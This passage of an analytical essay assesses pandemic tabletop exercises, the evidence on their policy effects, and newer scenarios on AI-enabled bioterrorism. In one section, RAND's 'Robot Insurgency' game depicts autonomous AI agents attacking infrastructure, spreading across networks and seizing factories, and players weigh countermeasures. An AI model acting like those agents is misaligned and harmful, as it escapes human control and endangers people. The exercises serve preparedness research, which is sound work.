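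The South Korean drill is the clearest case of an exercise changing a response. Kim, Kang and colleagues report in *Early Laboratory Preparedness of the Korea Disease Control and Prevention Agency* that it showed the need for a test that could detect any coronavirus, human or animal. The agency had one ready in early January and used it to confirm the country's first case on January 20. By January 24, two weeks before the U.S. CDC's faulty kits came out, all 18 regional public laboratories could run the test.

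This is the agency's own account, and press reports overstated the exercise's importance. They credited it with the procedure for identifying an unknown pathogen, but Kim and colleagues date that work to 2018. Kim and colleagues also say that early reports of a suspected coronavirus in Wuhan helped prompt the new test. Still, the link between the exercise and the test is much stronger than any link found for Dark Winter. The exercise addressed a narrow question, and the participants ran the laboratory that could answer it and didn't have to persuade a legislature. They had also been through a 2015 outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus disease, which supports Morrison's argument.

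### Does Toner's explanation rescue the method?

Toner attributes the inaction to what he calls "panic-neglect cycles". When something terrible happens, "everybody's hair gets set on fire", as he told Virginia Medicine in January 2022, but once it is over, they neglect preparedness until the next event. He said that most hospitals, including his own, had not taken the threat of a severe pandemic seriously. He also cited the hospital chief's choice of the parking garage.

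The garage example rebuts one criticism of exercises, since a more accurate scenario, with better testing and faster vaccines, wouldn't have changed the chief's decision. But it also supports most of what the critics say about persuasion. In the same interview, Toner called for more federal and state money for hospitals, and for hospitals willing to spend more of their own money on spare staff and supplies, rather than for more exercises.

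A narrower defense still holds for exercises that include legislators. A hospital chief has to work within a given budget, but Congress can set aside money that hospitals may use only for preparedness, so they can't spend it on a parking garage instead. This is a good reason to include members of Congress, as the 2019 session did, though they have competing priorities too. Toner expected doctors and nurses to remember the lessons of COVID-19, but he was "less certain" that governments would still be paying for preparedness in five years, which would be early 2027.

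The cycles also suggest that an exercise may have the most effect when a real scare follows soon after. Officials who recently took part in it or were briefed on it already know what to ask for when money becomes available. Dark Winter, held three months before September 11, fits this well. If so, an exercise can steer political will but can't do much to create it. That is plausible, though it rests largely on one case, and it gives little reason to think Clade X achieved much, since it took place during a period of neglect.

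### What evaluation research measures

Researchers have studied tabletop exercises for years, but mostly by asking participants how the exercises went. *Designing and conducting tabletop exercises to assess public health preparedness* (Dausey, Buehler and Lurie, 2007) is based on 31 exercises that the research organization RAND ran with state and local health departments in 13 states between 2003 and 2006. The exercises lasted two to eight hours and covered smallpox, plague, anthrax, botulism, influenza and invented diseases. The researchers reviewed participants' evaluations and the reports written after each exercise.

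Nearly every department struggled with the same things, including disease surveillance, communication, working out who was in command, and finding room and staff for a surge of patients. One participant said they had pop-up tents and beds but not "pop-up people to staff them". These are the problems of Konyndyk's middle game, and tabletops exposed them more than a decade before COVID-19.

Health departments fairly consistently identified gaps that earlier exercises or real events had already exposed but nobody had fixed. The reasons included a lack of time and not knowing how to make the changes. The departments had trouble following through even though they didn't have to win over a skeptical Congress. Dausey and colleagues had the impression that performance improved over the years, but they never tested the same department twice, so the later departments may just have been better. They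 called the evidence on how best to run exercises "extremely thin".

The evidence hasn't grown much. Chambers, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing the design, conduct and evaluation of public health emergency preparedness exercises*, searched for research on what makes such exercises work and found 15 studies that met their criteria, including the RAND paper. Ten of them evaluated a single exercise. Most relied on participant surveys, debriefs and the organizers' own reflections, and only six gave enough information to satisfy more than half of the quality checks. The reviewers focused on design and did not set out to measure effects on policy. But they describe research on how exercises affect performance in real emergencies as underdeveloped, with only a few studies, mainly about healthcare settings and first responders.

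Chambers and colleagues discuss the Kirkpatrick model, a standard way to evaluate training by whether people liked it, learned from it and behaved differently afterward, and whether that produced results. Exercise studies mostly measure nothing beyond learning. One of the 15 studies surveyed participants again after one month and six months, which is longer than most but far too short to detect a change in a national budget. For Clade X or Event 201, the result that matters would be a law, a budget line or a stockpile that wouldn't otherwise exist, and none of these studies tracks anything like that.

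The Herald's *How well prepared was the UK to cope with a pandemic?* reports that 8 of the 22 recommendations from Exercise Cygnus were still incomplete in Scotland when COVID-19 struck. The unfinished ones included fitting protective equipment to staff and expanding social care, both of which mattered a great deal in 2020. The count implies that Scotland had completed the other 14, which is better than the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's harsh verdict might suggest. It doesn't show that Scotland acted because of the exercise, or that the completed items saved anyone. The inquiry still recommended a national pandemic exercise at least every three years. It wants governments to publish the findings within three months and, within six months, a plan naming who will do what.

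## How has the format changed since, and does it suit AI and other emerging technologies?

Before 2020, the organizers of pandemic exercises had to convince people that a severe pandemic could happen, which COVID-19 has made unnecessary. According to Stern, organizers now use exercises to remind leaders that the next pandemic may look nothing like the last one. "Just having lived through COVID doesn't prepare us for all future events," Inglesby told him.

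Catastrophic Contagion, which the Center ran with the WHO and the Gates Foundation in Brussels on October 23, 2022, fits that description. The Center's *Acknowledgments* for the exercise list Toner first among 13 staff members, without giving their roles. The players were Bill Gates and ten current and former health ministers and senior health officials from countries including Senegal, Liberia, India and Singapore. According to the Center's *Catastrophic Contagion*, they took part in simulated meetings of a WHO emergency advisory board. They faced a virus that was deadlier than COVID-19 and hit children and young people hardest.

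Toner told Stern that some of the players struggled to set COVID-19 aside. "They kept coming back to, 'Well, in COVID we did this,'" he said. Organizers invite such people partly for their experience, but a response that made sense for a disease that mostly killed the old could be wrong for one that kills the young. School closures are the obvious example. The players disagreed about them and about travel restrictions, and the Center concluded that COVID-19 had not settled these questions.

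Its other lessons were about trust, misinformation, fairer sharing of scarce supplies, and a permanent international network of public health leaders. The exercise already featured a similar network, called the "Pandemic Corps", so here too the staff seem to have had a recommendation in mind beforehand. Two changes do respond to complaints about the earlier exercises. Stern reports that the scenario took into account how governments treat expert advice. The Center also called for operational exercises alongside tabletops, and for political leaders to take part with health leaders, though most of its players in Brussels came from public health.

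### How hard should an exercise be?

Inglesby told Stern that too many exercises protect participants from feeling demoralized, and that he would prefer "exercising to the point of failure". Nuzzo, who had criticized the lack of functional exercises before COVID-19, warned that players who feel overwhelmed will disengage. She compared exercises to weight training, where nobody starts by dropping a 200-pound barbell on a beginner's chest.

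Inglesby has a good point, because an exercise that everyone passes can't show where a response would break. But a grim scenario with a fixed ending, like Clade X's, can't either. To find a real point of failure, organizers have to make the task harder until a particular plan stops working, then record which plan it was.

Functional exercises more easily reveal specific problems that can be fixed. CIDRAP's *Using fake avian flu patients, researchers show need for faster action* describes surprise drills in which mock patients went to health facilities. Staff screened for symptoms in 93 percent of cases but asked about exposure to avian flu in only 10 percent. A manager can correct that and run the drill again. A tabletop for health ministers rarely produces a finding this specific.

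Nuzzo's comparison also assumes that people come back for more training. An agency that holds an exercise every year can raise the difficulty each time, but a minister who attends once can't work up to harder exercises. For one-off events like Toner's, Nuzzo's warning probably matters more than Inglesby's complaint.

### Outbreaks engineered with AI

Clade X had already featured an engineered virus. In more recent scenarios, someone makes the virus with the help of artificial intelligence. In February 2024, 24 leaders played one of these scenarios alongside the annual Munich Security Conference. FP Analytics' *Fighting 'Smart' Pandemics* (2024) describes how pairs of players represented governments, the WHO, drug companies and a fictional AI coalition. At first they discussed vaccines, supplies and public trust. Then they learned that a terrorist group had designed the virus with AI tools,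 and the discussion moved to weapons investigations and laboratory security.

NTI and the conference ran a more detailed exercise in February 2025, funded by Open Philanthropy. *Safeguarding Against Global Catastrophe* (Severance, O'Prey et al., 2025) calls its subject AIxBio, the field where AI and the life sciences meet. The 14 players included AI specialists from Beijing, a German military microbiologist, two people from the synthetic DNA company Twist Bioscience, and Beth Cameron, who had watched Clade X from the audience. Ernest Moniz of NTI and the German diplomat Wolfgang Ischinger co-chaired the exercise.

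The scenario begins in July 2026 with an outbreak in several cities of a fictional country, Ankovia. The virus is a modified relative of one that usually gives children a mild respiratory illness, but this version can invade the nervous system and paralyze people. By August, investigators have traced it to KILL-9, an apocalyptic group that includes trained virologists. The group had posed as a biotechnology startup to buy its materials and used biological design tools, AI models trained on biological data to predict or propose things such as protein structures. A year later, a vaccine is only just arriving, and the pandemic has caused more than 850 million cases and 60 million deaths.

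In the last round, the players became a commission of inquiry and judged six ways to prevent the misuse of such tools:

| Measure | How it would work | What the players thought |
|---|---|---|
| Managed access | Users show who they are and why they need a powerful tool | Most promising, and unlikely to hold back science if done well |
| Incentives | Governments and funders reward good security, for instance through grant conditions | Support, especially for national schemes |
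| Built-in screening | The tool checks its own designs for danger | Valuable but hard to build; one player said current versions "aren't very good" |
| Codes of conduct | Researchers agree on shared standards | Easy to adopt, but several players feared "security theater" |
| Punishment | Governments prosecute or sanction misuse | Sharp disagreement |
| Limits on training data | Developers can't freely use sensitive biological data | Least support, since so much of the data is already public |

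This shows which proposals informed people would drop, which is more useful than general agreement that something must be done. Players also agreed that existing security regimes, such as the Biological Weapons Convention, can't keep up with AI, but they had little interest in creating new ones. They wanted an international forum to assess the risks, and they wanted the people who build the tools to take the lead on safeguards. Several praised DNA companies' voluntary screening of orders as a model. Severance and colleagues don't say whether the players from Twist were among them.

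Severance and colleagues say their four recommendations are their own and do not necessarily reflect the players' views. They want governments, industry and philanthropies to fund research on safeguards, and countries to set up AI safety institutes that cover biology. They also call for a global platform to spread good practice, such as NTI's own AIxBio Global Forum, and for health and security agencies to use AI for defense.

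One of their findings is overstated. They write that the scenario is plausible, and that players thought the exercise "demonstrated" that existing and emerging tools offer a feasible route to a pandemic pathogen. A story in which KILL-9 succeeds can't demonstrate that. The evidence is the players' expert judgment, which they had before the exercise, and they didn't entirely agree. Some argued that AI does little to make materials and equipment easier to get, or to supply the hands-on skill that laboratory work requires.

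The discussion mostly passed over how much the death toll in the disease model depends on the supply of ventilators. One infected person in ten needs a ventilator, and nine in ten of these patients seek treatment. Of those who get a ventilator, 95 percent survive, while everyone who needs one and doesn't get it dies. With enough ventilators, about 1.5 percent of infected people would die. Instead, 7 percent die, because the model assumes only about 660,000 ventilators worldwide and each patient needs one for 28 days. For the same number of infections, enough ventilators would have cut deaths from 60 million to roughly 12 million.

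None of the four recommendations deals with hospital capacity, because the organizers had chosen to discuss preventing misuse. Still, this is the same neglect of the middle of an outbreak that Konyndyk had complained about. It also supports Toner's point to Contagion that preparing for one kind of outbreak helps with the others, since hospitals need ventilators whether or not AI helped design the virus.

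CEPI, which funds vaccine development, took that approach in an exercise it ran in Malaysia in June 2026 with RAND and Brown University's Pandemic Center. *New models of health-defence collaboration* (Hebbeler, Cameron and Zakaria, 2026) describes the scenario, in which an unknown pathogen appears on a docked naval vessel and at a music festival in a port city. The players, senior health and defense leaders, did not know where it came from. Both groups gave top priority to sustained investment in medical countermeasures, aiming to have a vaccine within 100 days.

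### A cyberattack by nobody

RAND researchers have extended the format from disease to AI. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency. Ten or more players act as the president's senior national security advisers, much as in Clade X, but for only two hours and with no preparation. In the first half, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who launched it. A week later in the story, the players learn that AI agents acting on their own were responsible. The agents are spreading through the world's computer systems and taking over factories, for reasons nobody understands.

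The most interesting result was that how players wanted to deal with China depended on who was behind the attack. Players who suspected Beijing saw an act of war and wanted to prepare for a move on Taiwan. If rogue AI was responsible, they needed China's help quickly to lock down networks. The United States could hardly do both, so the players wanted a way to trace such attacks fast and a private channel to Beijing set up in advance. They also looked for steps that made sense whoever was to blame, such as isolating data centers that might be compromised.

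Because the script didn't identify the attacker, the exercise was bound to make tracing the attack seem important. But the conflict between the two responses to China is a real finding about the problem, and it holds even if the scenario is unlikely.

In other places the players mostly found out what they didn't know. They wanted to shut down vulnerable machines but couldn't say which ones, or whether the government could do it. They fell back on the Department of Homeland Security's standard categories for a list of infrastructure to protect. Some wanted civilians to destroy dangerous devices, while others thought vigilantes would wreck equipment the country needed. Ideas for fighting the AI ranged from cutting off an infected data center to using electromagnetic pulse weapons.

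Of the 50 players across the four runs, 17 were current or former government officials and the rest were analysts, including nine junior analysts in one group of 12, so the exercise is a weak guide to how a real cabinet would behave. But RAND can compare several groups facing the same crisis, which Toner's single performances didn't allow. It has since done this on a larger scale in *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026), with ten exercises and 119 participants responding to the accidental release of an AI-generated virus. The participants' top priority was better disease surveillance and early warning, which would also help against a natural outbreak.

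Other organizations have taken up the format. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) describes Intelligence Rising, a game begun in 2018 in which players act as states and companies competing to build powerful AI. *AI National Security Scenarios* came out of a day of discussion that CIGI, a Canadian think tank, held with Canada's Privy Council Office in spring 2025. In a CSIS exercise in July 2026, members of Congress responded to simulated AI-enabled Chinese cyberattacks (DiMolfetta, *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game*, 2026). That October, Japan's finance minister said the G7 intended to hold drills on AI risks to finance, according to EconoTimes' *G7 Plans Tabletop Exercises on Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2026).

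Toner doesn't seem to have said anything publicly about AI. Other staff at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security have published work on AI and biology. In May 2023, the university's applied physics laboratory led an exercise, with an industry group, on leaked data, altered databases and compromised laboratory equipment during an outbreak (Johns Hopkins APL, 2023). Toner's group did not run it.

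### What can a scenario without precedent teach?

Toner's scenarios drew on past epidemics, on disease models with a long history, and on government jobs that people had actually held. The 2025 Munich scenario is partly based on similar evidence. Its designers took the rate of spread from 2022 outbreaks of the parent virus in North America. They took the effect of distancing and masks from COVID-19, which fills a gap in the Event 201 model. But they made up the share of patients who become paralyzed, and they had no past AI-engineered pandemic to draw on. The players drew historical comparisons to Aum Shinrikyo and al Qaeda, whose biological weapons programs failed.

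Robot Insurgency has much less evidence to draw on. The National Security Council is real, but it has never had to decide how to fight software with unknown motives, and no past event shows how fast such agents would spread or what would stop them. There are precedents for people misusing AI. Curi (2026), in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, cites a hacker who allegedly used AI tools to steal the data of tens of thousands of South Korean bank customers. Such precedents help a designer write the first half of the RAND scenario more than the second.

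Government roles are becoming less certain for pandemics as well. CGSR (2026), a research center at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, noted after a workshop that the United States had stood down several biosecurity institutions, including the White House's coordinating function. Players assigned that role in an exercise may now be practicing a job that no longer exists.

The facts about AI also change quickly. In April 2024, FP Analytics wrote that chatbots generally didn't give would-be attackers information they couldn't get elsewhere. In their foreword to the 2025 report, Moniz and Ischinger wrote that Anthropic had found its latest model could help someone with basic technical training develop a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon. An AI scenario could be out of date in the time Toner's exercises took to prepare. RAND's short format, set 12 to 18 months ahead, suits the subject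 better.

The lack of precedent also gives designers more power over what players believe. In Brussels, Toner's players relied too heavily on their memories of COVID-19, but those memories also helped them object to anything unrealistic. Few people can do that when the script has an AI take over a factory. Running the same scenario with many groups doesn't solve this, because every group gets the same assumptions. RAND plans to compare results across different scenarios, which should help more.

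Defenders of these exercises reply that rehearsal helps most with unfamiliar risks. Smith and colleagues argue that the effects of very advanced AI are too uncertain for governments to rely mainly on policy made in advance, so policy will probably develop through crises. They say games are useful when nobody yet knows which factors matter or how they are related. Rich Girven, who worked on RAND's AI-generated virus exercises, likewise sees the exercises as a way to bring feedback into a field that is "still largely speculative".

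This reply makes a convincing case that tabletop exercises can raise useful questions, but a much weaker one that they can answer them. Hospitals already know they will need masks in a pandemic, so another tabletop may add little, whereas two hours of Robot Insurgency revealed a conflict over China that officials could start working on now. But the players couldn't learn whether isolating a data center would stop the agents, so a confident recommendation on that would be a guess. Engineers would have to test real systems to find out.

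AI companies are holding exercises too. Curi reports that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies are privately gaming out the public and political revolt that could follow an AI catastrophe, most likely a cyberattack. An OpenAI spokesperson confirmed that the company runs preparedness exercises but said it doesn't treat the scenarios as inevitable, and Anthropic declined to comment. Much of the planning is about educating members of Congress, because the executives want to shape the laws that leaders will turn to after a catastrophe. That is shrewd, because exercises seem to have the most influence just after a scare. But these companies have a large stake in those laws. Toner's team streamed Event 201 live and published its model so outsiders could find mistakes, which they can't do with a private exercise.
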